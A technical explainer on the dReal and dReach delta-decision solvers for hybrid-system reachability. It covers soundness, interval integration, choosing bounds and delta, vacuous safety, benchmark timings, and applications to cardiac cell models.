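The third condition makes "unsat" sound. If the constraints have a solution in the initial domain, pruning never removes it, and splitting keeps it because the two halves cover the whole box. The solution is always in the box under examination or in one on the stack, so the stack cannot run out before the solver answers "delta-sat". An "unsat" answer therefore means that the initial domain contains no solution. This holds regardless of δ or how tight the enclosures are.

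Forward pruning satisfies this condition because its enclosure contains all true end states. If a trajectory from X₀ ends in Xₜ after a time in T, its end state lies in the intersection of the enclosure and Xₜ. The same reasoning applies to the other two operators.

Gao and colleagues (2012) show by example that the solver can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Without the first, an operator could keep enlarging boxes, and the search would never end. Without the second, an operator could shrink the interval [−1, 1] for the equation x² + 1 = 0 to the single point 1. The solver would then return "delta-sat", although x² + 1 equals 2 there. Without the third, an operator could empty every box, and every formula would appear to have no solution.

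The reasoning behind "delta-sat" needed correcting. The 2012 proof makes the final box so small that f itself varies by less than δ on it. But the second condition concerns the interval extension of f, whose output can be much wider than f's true range. If the extension always returned the whole real line, an operator that pruned nothing would meet all three conditions, and the solver would answer "delta-sat" to every formula.

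The 2013 paper closes this gap by limiting the width of the extension to the larger of δ and a constant times the width of the box. The solver also keeps splitting until the extension is narrower than δ. If an interval narrower than δ contains zero, all its values lie within δ of zero, so every point of the final box satisfies the weakened constraint. Gao and colleagues credit Eggers and Fränzle with pointing out the gap.

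These guarantees apply to the algorithm rather than its implementation. Because the intervals have floating-point endpoints, the program must also round every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up. A programming error in any of the three packages could still produce a wrong "unsat".

### How a validated integrator encloses solutions

An ordinary numerical solver computes approximate values at a series of times and at best estimates the error. A validated integrator such as CAPD computes sets guaranteed to contain the true solutions for all start values in a box at once. The usual method takes two stages per time step.

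The first stage finds a rough enclosure R, a box that the solutions cannot leave during the step. A box R qualifies if X₀ + [0, h]·g(R) lies inside R, where X₀ is the set of start values, h is the length of the step and g is the right-hand side of the differential equation. Under this condition, solutions that moved at any of the speeds that occur in R, for any time up to h, would still be in R. For dx/dt = −x with start values in [1, 2] and h = 0.1, the guess R = [0.8, 2] works. The speeds on R lie between −2 and −0.8, so solutions only fall, and by at most 0.2 during the step, which keeps them between 0.8 and 2.

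The rough enclosure exists only if the step is short enough. For h = 1, no interval R passes this test, even though the true solutions are well behaved, so the integrator has to use a shorter step.

The second stage uses a Taylor expansion to compute a much tighter enclosure for the end of the step. In the example, x(h) = x₀(1 − h) + (h²/2)·x″(τ) for some time τ within the step. The value of τ is unknown, but x″ = x here, so x″(τ) lies in R. The remainder is therefore between 0.005 · 0.8 = 0.004 and 0.005 · 2 = 0.01. Adding this to 0.9 · [1, 2] gives the enclosure [0.904, 1.81]. The exact range is about [0.9048, 1.8097]. One more Taylor term tightens the enclosure to [0.9046, 1.8099].

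How the integrator evaluates the expansion also matters. If it computed x₀ − 0.1x₀ instead of 0.9x₀, interval arithmetic would treat the two occurrences of x₀ as independent and return [0.8, 1.9]. The interval would widen at every step, even though the true solutions get closer together.

In a doctoral thesis on combining SAT solvers with differential equations, Kolarik instead interprets the equations as simulation tools do, so that the solver can handle problems of industrial size. An "unsat" answer from such a solver applies to the simulated trajectories and does not by itself rule out a true solution that behaves differently.

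### The wrapping effect

With several variables, there is a further source of error even if the integration is otherwise exact. The equations dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, for example, rotate the plane at constant speed. An upright square of start values keeps its size and shape, but after an eighth of a turn it stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If the integrator continues from this box, the sides grow by the same factor with each further eighth of a turn. After a full turn, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

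This is the wrapping effect, and in this example shorter steps make it worse. Each step adds less growth, but there are more steps, and the growth over a full turn approaches a factor of e^(2π), about 535, as the step length approaches zero. Many validated integrators therefore store tilted boxes or curved sets between steps.

Better sets inside the integrator only partly solve the problem for dReal, because ICP stores its variables as axis-aligned boxes and must enclose the end of every flow in such a box before the next flow begins. According to *HySIA* (2017), which presents another interval-based tool for hybrid automata, dReach and several similar tools suffer from wrapping because they handle integration, guards and jumps as separate steps, each with its own overapproximation. HySIA treats a flow and the following jump as one combined function and encloses its result once. The method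 works best when the initial uncertainty is small.

Wrapping cannot cause a false "unsat", because an inflated enclosure still contains every true solution. However, it weakens pruning, so more boxes survive. The solver can split the start box to get smaller enclosures, but each split adds more integrations, and splitting no longer helps in practice if the enclosures grow too fast. Gao and colleagues reported in 2014 that CAPD's enclosures blow up on a three-variable polynomial system, and that their tool does not finish on it in a reasonable time. They note that another tool for computing reachable sets could replace CAPD.

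### Help from invariants and derivative bounds

*A quantifier-free SMT encoding of non-linear hybrid automata* (Cimatti, Mover and Tonetta, 2012) describes invariants as a well-known source of complexity, because each one contains an implicit universal quantifier over time. But invariants also help the solver prune. It can intersect each enclosure with the states that the invariant permits, and if the intersection is empty at some time, it can discard that duration and all longer ones.

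Suppose splitting has narrowed the ball's initial height to between 5 and 6. With the corrected drag, the ball reaches the floor after 1.40 to 1.62 time units. The model file allows up to 3 time units for each stay in a mode, but the invariant x ≥ 0 rules out any time after 1.62, so CAPD does not need to compute the trajectory beyond that point.

The formal definition that Gao and colleagues gave in 2013 is too weak for this purpose because it applies the invariant only at times within T, the current interval for the duration. In the flight under a low ceiling, the ball rises above the permitted height and comes down again. If the solver has already narrowed T to the moments around the landing, the height satisfies the invariant throughout T, so the operator discards nothing. To exclude such a flight, the solver has to check the enclosures from time zero onwards, as the accompanying text's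 mention of following the trajectory suggests.

The solver can use bounds on the derivatives to do some pruning before it runs the integrator. If every derivative lies between l and u, the state after time t lies in X₀ + t·[l, u]. In the example dx/dt = −x, suppose an invariant keeps x between 0 and 2. Then x falls at a rate of at most 2, so a trajectory that starts at 1 or above needs at least 0.25 time units to reach 0.5. This estimate removes a quarter of the time interval, and integration then raises the lower bound on the time to 0.693. The estimate resembles the first stage of validated integration, except that the invariant provides the set R in advance.

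### The running times of 2013 and 2014

Gao and colleagues published tables of running times in their 2013 paper on differential equations and their 2014 paper on hybrid systems, all measured on a 3.4 GHz Intel Core i7 with 16 GB of memory. The largest formula in the 2013 table came from a heart-cell model of atrial fibrillation. With 55 jumps, it contained 280 nonlinear differential equations and 616 variables, and dReal found it delta-sat after 19,990 seconds, about five and a half hours.

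For that model, dReal's solving time grew only moderately with the number of jumps, from about 87 seconds per flow at 7 jumps to about 357 at 55. All these formulas were delta-sat, but the same table also contains quick refutations. dReal refuted a formula for 40 jumps of the bouncing ball in 0.27 seconds, less time than it took to find a witness for 20 jumps.

Reducing delta added little solving time in the few cases that the 2013 table covers. Making delta ten times smaller increased the time from 52.9 to 57.7 seconds for the electronic oscillator with two jumps, and from 0.57 to 2.21 seconds for the ball with 20 jumps. The worst-case bounds allow far steeper increases.

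Several models appear in both tables:

| Model | Jumps | Delta | Answer | Time, 2013 | Time, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 4 modes | 3 | 0.001 | delta-sat | 43.1 s | 0.43 s |
| Atrial fibrillation, 8 modes | 7 | 0.001 | delta-sat | 699 s | 10.5 s |
| Atrial fibrillation, 8 modes | 23 | 0.001 | delta-sat | 4,528 s | 135 s |
| Electronic oscillator | 2 | 0.01 | delta-sat | 52.9 s | 3.14 s |
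| Electronic oscillator | 11 | 0.01 | unsat | 7.75 s | 0.97 s |
| Prostate cancer treatment | 2 | 0.005 | delta-sat | 345.84 s | 345.84 s |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 10 | 0.01 | delta-sat | 0.25 s | 8.06 s |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 20 | 0.01 | delta-sat | 0.57 s | 39.2 s |

The solver became about 33 times faster on the heart-cell model with 23 jumps and almost 70 times slower on the ball with 20 jumps. Gao and colleagues do not explain either change. Both papers list the same three packages without version numbers, and the 2014 paper does not mention a new pruning method.

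The heart-cell formulas also differ between 2013 and 2014. Those of 2013 have 11 variables per flow, although the entry for 23 jumps lists 246 variables, probably a misprint for 264. Those of 2014 have 12 variables per flow plus five more. The counts of differential equations are not comparable either. For 23 jumps, the 2013 table lists 120 equations, five for each of the 24 flows, while the 2014 table lists 40, five for each of the eight modes.

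For the cancer model, the two times agree to the hundredth of a second although the number of variables differs, so the 2014 time was probably copied from the older table. The ball is the only model with the same number of variables in both tables, and its recorded trajectories are also the same size, so a larger formula cannot explain why it became slower. A change in the solver or its settings could have slowed the ball and sped up the heart-cell model, but the published figures are not enough to identify one.

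## Choosing the bounds and reading the answer

Besides writing the equations, a dReach user must choose the number of jumps k, the time limit M for each stay in a mode, a domain for every variable, and δ. Kong and colleagues set defaults of k = 3 and δ = 0.001, but no default suits every model, and a poor choice can lead to an answer that is formally correct but useless in practice. The bouncing ball shows how this happens, since with the drag signs corrected, its motion has an exact solution to compare with the tool's answers.

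### What the ball can reach

Measure heights in metres and times in seconds, and release the ball from rest at a height h between 5 and 15 m. It lands at a speed v with v² = (g/D)(1 − e^(−2Dh)), leaves the floor at u = 0.9v, and rises to a height of ln(1 + Du²/g)/(2D). With g = 9.8 and D = 0.45, this gives:

| Drop height | Time to land | Landing speed | Height after one bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
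| 5 m | 1.40 s | 4.641 m/s | 0.6537 m |
| 8 m | 2.04 s | 4.665 m/s | 0.6589 m |
| 15 m | 3.54 s | 4.667 m/s | 0.6593 m |

Drag holds the landing speed close to its limit of 4.667 m/s, so ten extra metres of fall add less than 6 mm to the rebound.

Now let the goal be the rising mode with at least a certain height, reached with one jump. The correct answers depend on the threshold and on delta:

| Goal | Original model | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.00001 |
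|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.65 | reachable | delta-unsafe | delta-unsafe | delta-unsafe | delta-unsafe |
| At least 0.6595 | unreachable | either | either | either | safe |
| At least 0.70 | unreachable | either | safe | safe | safe |

The best possible rebound falls short of the 0.6595 threshold by a quarter of a millimetre. With δ = 0.001, the weakened goal begins at 0.6585, which an ordinary ball reaches if dropped from about 7.2 m or more, so dReach may answer "delta-unsafe". With δ = 0.0001, the weakened goal begins at 0.6594, which no ordinary ball reaches. "Delta-unsafe" is still a correct answer because delta also loosens the fall, the bounce and the rise.

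### Depth, time and domains

The depth k depends on the question. Finding the height after the first bounce takes one jump. Finding the highest point after the fifth bounce takes nine, or ten if the goal requires the ball to be in the falling mode again. If a controller can switch once every p seconds and the requirement covers T seconds, k has to be about T/p. For some models, no k is enough. The ball, for example, loses at least a tenth of its speed at each bounce, so its flights get shorter and infinitely many bounces fit into a finite time.

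A lower limit on the depth is sometimes necessary too. The example on dReal's project page uses the options `-k 10 -l 10`, which restrict the check to exactly ten jumps. Its goal is a falling ball at a height of at least 0.45. A ball released at 5 m satisfies that before it moves, so without the lower limit dReach could stop at zero jumps with a trivial witness. But with both options set to 10, a "safe" answer covers only trajectories with exactly ten jumps.

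Computing time also limits the depth. *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* tests STLmc, a newer tool that can use dReal, with a bound of 20 for linear models, 10 for polynomial models and 5 for models with differential equations, and a timeout of 60 minutes. STLmc's bound counts both jumps and the moments when part of the required property becomes true or false.

The time limit M should exceed the longest possible stay in any mode. To test this, the analyst can add a clock, a variable c with dc/dt = 1 that every jump resets to zero, and check whether c can come close to M. It can for the ball with M = 3, because a ball dropped from 15 m is still in the air after 3 seconds. With M = 4, dReach can prove that c never reaches 3.6, so the limit no longer cuts off any fall. If a system can stay in one mode indefinitely, no M passes this test, and the claim covers only runs that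 spend at most M in each mode before jumping or ending.

Domains have to contain every value that a trajectory can take, including values the engineer does not expect. Narrower domains reduce the worst-case running time, which grows exponentially with domain size, as Gao and colleagues point out, but they may exclude some of these values. A test similar to the clock test can help detect a domain that is too narrow. A flow is continuous, so a trajectory that leaves the domain while flowing must first pass close to its edge. If the limit on the ball's speed is 18, for example, the analyst can ask whether the speed ever reaches 17.9. Resets need a separate check because they can carry a variable past the edge in one step.

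### When "safe" means that nothing happened

The model file allows drops from up to 15 m but only 3 seconds in each mode. In 3 seconds the ball falls at most ln(cosh(3√(gD)))/D, which is 12.46 m. Balls released from higher than that never land in the model, so the formula for one jump has no solution with such a start, and dReach does not warn the user about this.

The gap does not affect the answer for the threshold of 0.70, because the missing balls would rise only to 0.6593, but it makes the answers to other questions misleading. Suppose the analyst adds a clock that stops at the first bounce and asks whether a ball can land more than 3.2 seconds after its release. The answer is "safe", although a real ball dropped from 15 m would land after 3.54 seconds.

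This kind of safety is called vacuous, because the model avoids the unsafe set only by having no trajectories that could get there. A narrow domain can have the same effect. If the modeller limits the velocity to the range from −4 to 4, no ball can land, because even the slowest hits the floor at a speed of 4.64. A height of at least 0.65 is then unreachable, although every real ball in the permitted range rises higher than that. An invariant x ≥ 0.01 in the falling mode would stop the ball just above the floor, so the guard x = 0 would never be true. A guard that requires v ≥ 1 at landing contradicts the invariant v ≤ 0, an easy mistake if one thinks of downward velocity as positive.

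Published models contain such errors. With the signs printed in the 2015 tool paper, no ball reaches the floor. The ball in the 2014 theory preprint never reaches it either, but for a different reason. Gao and colleagues start it at height 10 with zero velocity, and the printed invariant of the falling mode is x ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0. If the constant g is negative, the ball violates the invariant as soon as it moves. If g is positive, the ball accelerates upwards. In both cases, "safe" is a correct answer to every question about what happens after the first bounce.

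A few extra queries expose most of these faults. For the ball with the corrected signs and M = 3, they are:

| Query | Answer for a sound model | Answer for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the ball enter the rising mode at all? | delta-unsafe | delta-unsafe |
| Can it do so if it starts at 12.5 m or higher? | delta-unsafe | safe |
| Can the clock reach 2.99 in the falling mode? | safe | delta-unsafe |
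| Can the speed reach 17.9? | safe | safe |
| Can the ball rise to 0.65 after a bounce? | delta-unsafe | delta-unsafe |

The last query is a positive control, meaning the analyst already knows that its target is reachable. It succeeds here even though the model has lost a quarter of the starting heights, because a "delta-unsafe" answer needs only one trajectory. The query that starts at 12.5 m reveals the fault because it tests the end of the range separately.

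If dReach returns "safe" when one of these queries checks whether a mode can be entered, the mode is certainly unreachable within the bounds. This answer is exact, and it reveals a fault in the guards, invariants or domains. A "delta-unsafe" answer is weaker evidence that the model works, because the ball may have passed only through a loosened guard.

### How small delta has to be

Delta loosens each constraint separately, so the total error of a trajectory can exceed δ. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with their own weakened bouncing ball. At the bounce, the guard x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ, and the reset, which normally leaves the height unchanged, may shift it by up to δ. In the query about the rebound, the ball can gain up to δ in height at each of three points: when it lands slightly above the floor, during the reset, and at the end of the rise. The goal is also lowered by δ. The velocity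 may be off by δ at the end of the fall and by another δ at the reset, which together add about 0.45δ to the height.

The loosening adds up to about 4.45δ. "Delta-unsafe" is therefore a correct answer for the threshold of 0.6595 when delta is above roughly 0.00006, and for 0.70 when it is above roughly 0.009. In general, to rule out this answer, delta has to be smaller than the safety margin divided by a factor that depends on how many constraints contribute and how strongly.

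That factor can be very large if the dynamics amplify errors, because each flow starts from the shifted end state of the one before. Under dx/dt = 2x, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of e⁶, about 403, in 3 seconds. With δ = 0.001, a shift of 0.001 at the start becomes about 0.4 at the end. If a jump leads into a second flow of the same kind, the original shift grows to about 163. To keep the total shift after both flows below 0.01, δ would have to be about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

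At the opposite extreme, drag makes the ball's trajectories converge, so an error in the drop height has almost disappeared by the time the ball lands. The direction in which the dynamics push neighbouring trajectories determines whether an error grows or shrinks. The equations dx/dt = 2x and dx/dt = −2x have the same Lipschitz constant, but the first enlarges an error and the second shrinks it by the same factor.

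The effect of delta also depends on the units. If the ball model is written in millimetres, delta = 0.001 means a thousandth of a millimetre, and "safe" is the only correct answer for the threshold of 0.6595 m. In kilometres, the same delta means one metre, and even a goal of 0.70 m is within the tolerance. One delta applies to heights, velocities and every other quantity, so the analyst should scale the variables so that delta is an acceptable error for each.

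### Checking a witness

After a "delta-unsafe" answer, the analyst should take a starting point from the witness and simulate the original equations from there, following the witness's sequence of modes. For the ball, the invariants determine when each jump happens. In a model such as the thermostat, where the heater may switch at any moment within a range, the analyst also has to take the time spent in each mode from the witness.

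If the simulated trajectory enters the unsafe set by much more than the simulator's numerical error, the original model is unsafe for practical purposes. A validated integrator can turn this evidence into a proof. If the trajectory does not reach the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, since another point in the witness or a different switching time may reach it. With a threshold of 0.6595 m and δ = 0.001, a witness might start at 8 m, from which the simulated ball rises to 0.6589 m, 0.6 mm too low. Because a higher drop always gives a higher rebound, simulating a drop from 15 m determines whether the ball can reach the threshold.

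The witness on dReal's project page passes this test. It starts between 8.72 and 8.73 m, and according to the page, the ball can reach 0.45 m after five bounces. Simulating from the middle of the interval gives a height of 0.65 m with the page's model file and 0.453 m with its mismatched formula, so the ball reaches the goal in both cases, but by only 3 mm with the formula. The run used δ = 0.1, which would have permitted a witness that missed the goal by far more than 3 mm, but a coarse delta does not make every witness spurious.

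If no simulated trajectory reaches the goal, the next step is to divide delta by ten and run dReach again. The procedure ends when dReach answers "safe", when a simulation confirms a witness, or when the solver takes too long. For Gao and colleagues' model of prostate cancer treatment, reducing delta from 0.005 to 0.002 raised the time by 5 per cent, from 346 to 363 seconds. That formula had a solution; refuting a formula close to the boundary can take much longer.

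If the best simulated trajectory stays a fixed distance from the unsafe set as delta decreases, a small enough delta will produce "safe". If the shortfall of successive witnesses shrinks along with delta, the system may touch the boundary exactly. In that case it is better to change the requirement than to keep reducing delta.

### Does "delta-unsafe" mean unsafe?

Kong and colleagues argue that because delta can be very small, a "delta-unsafe" answer shows that a tiny disturbance could make the system fail, and no physical system is free of disturbances. An exact method would classify such a system as safe and miss the problem. Gao and colleagues go further and claim that delta-decisions strengthen verification, provided delta is reasonable.

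The weakness of this argument is that some of the changes delta makes to the system's description correspond to nothing physical. An uneven floor might explain why a ball bounces a tenth of a millimetre too high, but the loosened reset also allows the ball to gain another tenth of a millimetre at the instant of the bounce, which has no physical cause. The same problem arises when delta loosens a counter in a program or a conservation law written as an equation. A witness that depends on breaking such a constraint describes a system nobody could build.

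The usual reply is that the user can reduce delta until the artificial disturbances no longer matter. This works whenever the original model has a positive margin, as the ball does for 0.6595. It fails when the system comes arbitrarily close to the unsafe set, as the thermostat does when all temperatures below 18 count as unsafe. The original argument is strongest in that case, because a system with no margin should be treated as unsafe.

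Delta-decisions do not always find robustness problems, because dReach may return "safe" when both answers are correct. For example, it may return "safe" for the threshold of 0.6595 with δ = 0.001, even though the ball would rise to 0.6604 and make the system unsafe if its coefficient of restitution were 0.901 instead of 0.9. A "safe" answer therefore does not guarantee a margin, and an analyst who needs one has to put it into the model by enlarging the unsafe set or by giving an uncertain coefficient a range instead of a single value.

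STLmc makes the margin an explicit setting, separate from the solver's delta. The tool checks requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for statements such as "whenever the temperatures differ by 4 degrees, the difference reverses within 10 seconds". In *STLmc*, Yu, Lee and Bae tighten the requirement by a threshold ε and search for a trajectory that violates the tightened version. If there is none, the original requirement holds with a margin of at least ε within the bounds.

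Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) do without a numerical delta in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*. They keep the exact meaning of the model but restrict how it can be written. Claims to be proved must use strict inequalities, and assumptions must use non-strict ones, so that a true claim stays true under a sufficiently small change. A controller may not test whether x equals v, because that would require checking infinitely many decimal places, but it may test whether x lies within 0.1 of v. For models with polynomial differential equations, they prove that every true reachability claim of this form has a proof, even with no limit on time or the number of repetitions.

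Abou El Wafa and Platzer agree with dReach's developers that exact ties are unrealistic, but in their approach the modeller decides where to put a tolerance. The bouncing ball's guard would become a narrow band around the floor, while the reset could stay exact. Their theorem concerns proofs that a system can reach a set, so it could confirm that a "delta-unsafe" system really is unsafe, but it does not provide proofs of safety.

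The recommendation to treat "delta-unsafe" as unsafe is therefore a sensible default when a decision cannot wait. Concluding that the original model is unsafe also requires a simulated or proved unsafe trajectory.

### The software today

Support for differential equations depends on the version of dReal. dReal3 accepts them through an input logic called QF_NRA_ODE (Zufferey, 2016). The README of its successor, dReal4 (version 4.21.06.2), lists no option for them, and the packages it installs include IBEX but not CAPD, the integrator dReal3 uses. The README does not rule out differential equations, but its contents suggest a solver for ordinary arithmetic constraints. dReal3 is therefore the safer choice for running dReach or writing flows directly.

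It is less clear whether anyone still maintains dReach. dReal's project page still presents the tool without stating its status, and the dReal4 README does not mention it. PyPI's *dReal4* page lists release 4.21.6.2, with some files added after the initial publication. gitmoss.fyi's *dReal* (2025) marks the solver as not maintained, but this catalogue entry is unreliable because it credits dReal to a university in Linz instead of Carnegie Mellon. The evidence suggests treating dReach as legacy software and keeping a copy of the exact solver version with any result.

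The older engine remains in use through STLmc, whose input format Yu and colleagues modelled on dReach's. According to its installation page, STLmc's archive includes dReal3. STLmc uses the solvers Z3 or Yices2 for linear and polynomial models and dReal for nonlinear differential equations. An optional two-step method first looks for promising sequences of events without the differential equations, then uses dReal to check them in parallel. Yu and colleagues report that, on a model of two connected rooms with thermostats, STLmc found a violation of one requirement in 15 seconds and verified another in 819 seconds. The package index piwheels lists two pre-releases of STLmc from August 2024 and one from January 2025.

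A user who moves a model from dReach to STLmc has to change the goal as well as the syntax, because the goal in dReach describes the states to avoid, while in STLmc it states the property that should hold. If the user copies the goal unchanged, STLmc will try to prove that the unsafe condition holds.

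## Reachability questions about heart cells, pacemakers and vehicles

The goal in a dReach model can be a desirable state rather than a dangerous one. In models of single heart cells, the goal is usually for the cell to fire, as a healthy cell does. An "unsat" answer then describes a diseased cell, and an analyst who expects the cell to work hopes for "delta-sat". In work on parking and flight, the goal is likewise a destination. In all these cases, the desired answer, "delta-sat", is less certain than "unsat" because it applies only to the weakened model.

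### How a heart cell fires

At rest, the inside of a heart muscle cell has a negative voltage relative to the outside. If current from neighbouring cells raises the voltage far enough, channels in the membrane open, the voltage rises sharply, and the cell contracts before the voltage falls back. This voltage pulse is called an action potential. A cell that no longer responds to stimuli in this way has lost its excitability. This can disturb the electrical waves that coordinate the heartbeat and lead to tachycardia, an abnormally fast beat, or fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers instead of pumping.

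Liu, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Parameter Synthesis for Cardiac Cell Hybrid Models Using δ-Decisions*, used dReach to study two models of this process. The Bueno-Cherry-Fenton (BCF) model has four state variables: a scaled voltage u, a fast gate v and two slow gates w and s. The gates represent ion channels and range from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The voltage determines the mode:

| Mode | Voltage | What happens | du/dt |
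|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u < θo | The cell rests | ε − u/τo1 |
| 2 | θo ≤ u < θw | Gate v starts to close | ε − u/τo2 |
| 3 | θw ≤ u < θv | Gate w closes too, and a calcium current flows | ε − 1/τso + ws/τsi |
| 4 | u ≥ θv | A sodium current drives u to its peak | as in mode 3, plus v(u − θv)(uu − u)/τfi |

Here ε is the external stimulus, uu is a constant that limits the voltage, and each τ is a time constant. Firing is all or nothing because of the sodium term. Once u passes θv, the term is positive and at first grows with u, so the rise in u reinforces itself until u approaches uu or gate v closes.

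The model uses sigmoids to describe changes in the cell that are too gradual for a jump between modes. Kong's *δ-Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems* gives the equation for gate s as ds/dt = (σ(u) − s)/τs1, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−2ks(u − us))). As the voltage u rises past the value us, σ(u) climbs smoothly from near 0 to near 1, and s follows with a delay set by τs1. The quantity τso in the table also varies with the voltage, as a weighted average of the constants τso1 and τso2. A second sigmoid shifts the weight from τso1 to τso2 as u increases.

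The other model, by Fenton and Karma (FK), has the same four modes but no gate s. The sigmoid appears directly in the model's voltage equation, so the calcium current responds to the voltage without delay.

### Which stimuli excite the cell, and which model has the right shape

For Liu and colleagues, a stimulus excites the cell if the model reaches mode 4. This is a convenient stand-in for a full action potential, because the sodium term is still zero at the moment of entry. They therefore also simulated a few witnesses, with a new stimulus every 500 milliseconds. All their runs used δ = 0.0001. The first six compare the two models:

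| Question | BCF | FK |
|---|---|---|
| Can a stimulus between 0.9 and 1.1 excite the cell? | delta-sat, 303 s | delta-sat, 216 s |
| Can a stimulus between 0 and 0.25 excite it? | unsat, 2.09 s | unsat, 0.78 s |
| Can the action potential have a spike and a dome? | delta-sat, 7,904 s | unsat, 0.06 s |

The second row is a proof that, in the models, no stimulus in the weak range excites either cell. Liu and colleagues wanted this result, since a healthy cell should not respond to electrical noise. The first row shows that at least one stimulus between 0.9 and 1.1 excites the weakened model, but not whether all of them do.

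The third row concerns the shape of the action potential. In recordings from the outer layer of the human heart wall, the voltage peaks sharply, dips and then rises again into a dome, a shape that cells from the inner layer lack. To test whether each model can reproduce this shape, Liu and colleagues added three modes to it. The first switches the stimulus off after 1 millisecond. The second starts at 10 milliseconds and requires u to stay between 1.0 and 1.15, which represents the dip. The third starts at 30 milliseconds and requires u to lie between 1.18 and 2.0, which represents the dome. They concluded that FK cannot reproduce the shape for any τsi between 1 and 2 and any us between 0.5 and 2, and is therefore unsuitable for studying outer-layer cells.

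The published description does not support this conclusion. At the jump from the dip to the dome, u must be at most 1.15 to satisfy one invariant and at least 1.18 to satisfy the other. Unless the jump changes the voltage, which the text does not mention, the jump is impossible in any model, and a delta of 0.0001 is far too small to close the gap. The file that produced the BCF witness must differ from the description. If the FK file did contain the contradiction, its "unsat" would be vacuous, and 0.06 seconds is about as long as such a refutation would take. A positive control, such as checking whether an artificial voltage curve of the right shape passes the test, would show whether the "unsat" is vacuous.

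The BCF run apparently used fixed parameter values, although the text gives the BCF and FK models the same ranges. In these runs, a formula without unknown parameters has 12 variables per flow plus five, and each unknown parameter adds two per flow plus one. With seven flows, this gives 89 variables without unknown parameters and 119 with two. BCF's formula has 89 and FK's has 119. Fixed values would not weaken the BCF result, which needs only one suitable set of values.

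### Parameter values that stop the cell from firing

Liu and colleagues then looked for parameter values for which the BCF cell can never reach mode 4. An earlier study by Grosu and co-workers had replaced the model's curves with simpler pieces, which changed its parameters, but dReach could work with the original parameters.

They used a binary search on τo1, the time constant of mode 1, moving to lower values when dReach returned "delta-sat" and to higher values when it returned "unsat". The search assumes that a single threshold separates the two kinds of value, which testing individual values cannot prove. So they also ran dReach once with τo1 free to take any value between 0 and 0.006, and it returned "unsat" in 0.76 seconds. A similar run excluded every value of τo2 between 0 and 0.13. These two results are proofs about the model that cover every value in their ranges.

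A hand calculation confirms both thresholds. In mode 1, du/dt = ε − u/τo1, so the voltage climbs towards ετo1 and never exceeds it. Since the stimulus ε is 1, the cell can leave mode 1 only if τo1 is greater than θo. The same reasoning for mode 2 shows that τo2 must be greater than θw. The search therefore recovered the model's two voltage thresholds, θo = 0.006 and θw = 0.13.

The calculation also shows how much the range depends on the stimulus. With a stimulus of 1.1, a cell with τo1 = 0.0058 reaches 0.00638 and leaves mode 1, although 0.0058 lies in the "disease-related" range. To cover every stimulus up to 1.1, the range would have to end at about 0.00545. The range is also extreme. The only value of τo1 for which the published table reports an excitable cell is 30.02, about 5,000 times the threshold. (It also lies far outside the stated search interval, which ends at 0.01.)

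A third condition combines τso1 and τso2. Liu and colleagues searched for the threshold of τso1 at several values of τso2, fitted a straight line to the results, and concluded that the cell cannot fire if 6.2τso1 + τso2 ≥ 9.9. Because the condition comes from a fitted line, even a correct version would be an unproven approximation.

The inequality is probably also reversed. Larger values of τso1 and τso2 weaken the outward current 1/τso and make it easier for the voltage to rise, so small values should be the harmful ones. This matches the paper's account of the search, which places the harmful values of τso1 between zero and the threshold, and its simulated example of a diseased cell, with τso1 = 1.2 and τso2 = 1.0, for which the left side is 8.44. But the table also lists an "unsat" for a box in which one parameter lies between 10 and 40 and the other between 0.5 and 2 (both are printed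 as τso1), which fits only the printed direction. Until someone reruns the model files, only the ranges for τo1 and τo2 are safe to use.

The work uses measurements in two places. According to Liu and colleagues, both models reproduce essential features of human ventricular cells, such as the duration of the action potential, and the spike-and-dome test uses a shape taken from recordings. They derived the ranges for loss of excitability from the equations alone and illustrated them with simulations of the same model.

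### Alternans

When the heart beats very fast, a heart cell may alternate between long and short action potentials. Cardiologists call this alternans and regard it as a warning sign of ventricular fibrillation. In *Bifurcation Analysis of Cardiac Alternans Using δ-Decidability*, Islam, Byrne and colleagues (2016) used dReach to find the parameter values at which alternans begins.

They chose the model of Mitchell and Schaeffer, which has only two state variables, a voltage v and a gate h:

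- dv/dt = hv²(1 − v)/τin − v/τout + Is
- dh/dt = (1 − h)/τopen if v < Vg, and −h/τclose if v ≥ Vg

A scaled voltage of 0 corresponds to −85 millivolts, and 1 corresponds to +20 millivolts. The stimulus Is equals 0.2 for the first millisecond of each cycle and zero for the rest. The model needs four modes because the stimulus can be on or off and the voltage can be above or below Vg.

Alternans is a property of successive beats, so a goal on v and h cannot express it. Islam and colleagues combined the model with an observer, a second automaton that monitors the first without affecting it. The observer waits two beats for the cell to settle, then measures the durations of the next two action potentials and computes their ratio r. The cell shows alternans if |r − 1| exceeds a tolerance, for example 0.01. Otherwise, the observer enters a trap mode that it cannot leave. The combined automaton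 has 11 modes. A second version reverses the comparison and accepts only cells without alternans.

To examine a parameter, they add it to the state as a variable whose derivative is zero, so it keeps its unknown initial value throughout. The search then treats an interval of values as follows:

1. Ask whether any value in the interval passes the test for alternans. If the answer is "unsat", the whole interval is free of alternans.
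2. Otherwise, ask whether any value passes the reversed test. If the answer is "unsat", the whole interval shows alternans.
3. If both answers are "delta-sat", halve the interval and examine each half, unless it is already no wider than delta. In that case, mark it as uncertain.

A "delta-sat" answer here only causes another split, so delta affects the width of the uncertain region but cannot put a value in the wrong class. The design works because the model is deterministic, so each parameter value has a single trajectory, which passes exactly one of the two tests.

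Except for the parameter under study, the time between stimuli was 300 milliseconds and τin, τout, τopen and τclose were 0.3, 6, 20 and 150. The results, with all times in milliseconds, were:

| Parameter | Tolerance | Alternans | No alternans | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between stimuli | 0.1 | 300 to 311.91 | from 311.912 | 22.3 h |
| Time between stimuli | 0.05 | 300 to 318.564 | from 318.567 | 22.5 h |
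| Time between stimuli | 0.01 | 300 to 332.4714 | from 332.4716 | 22.5 h |
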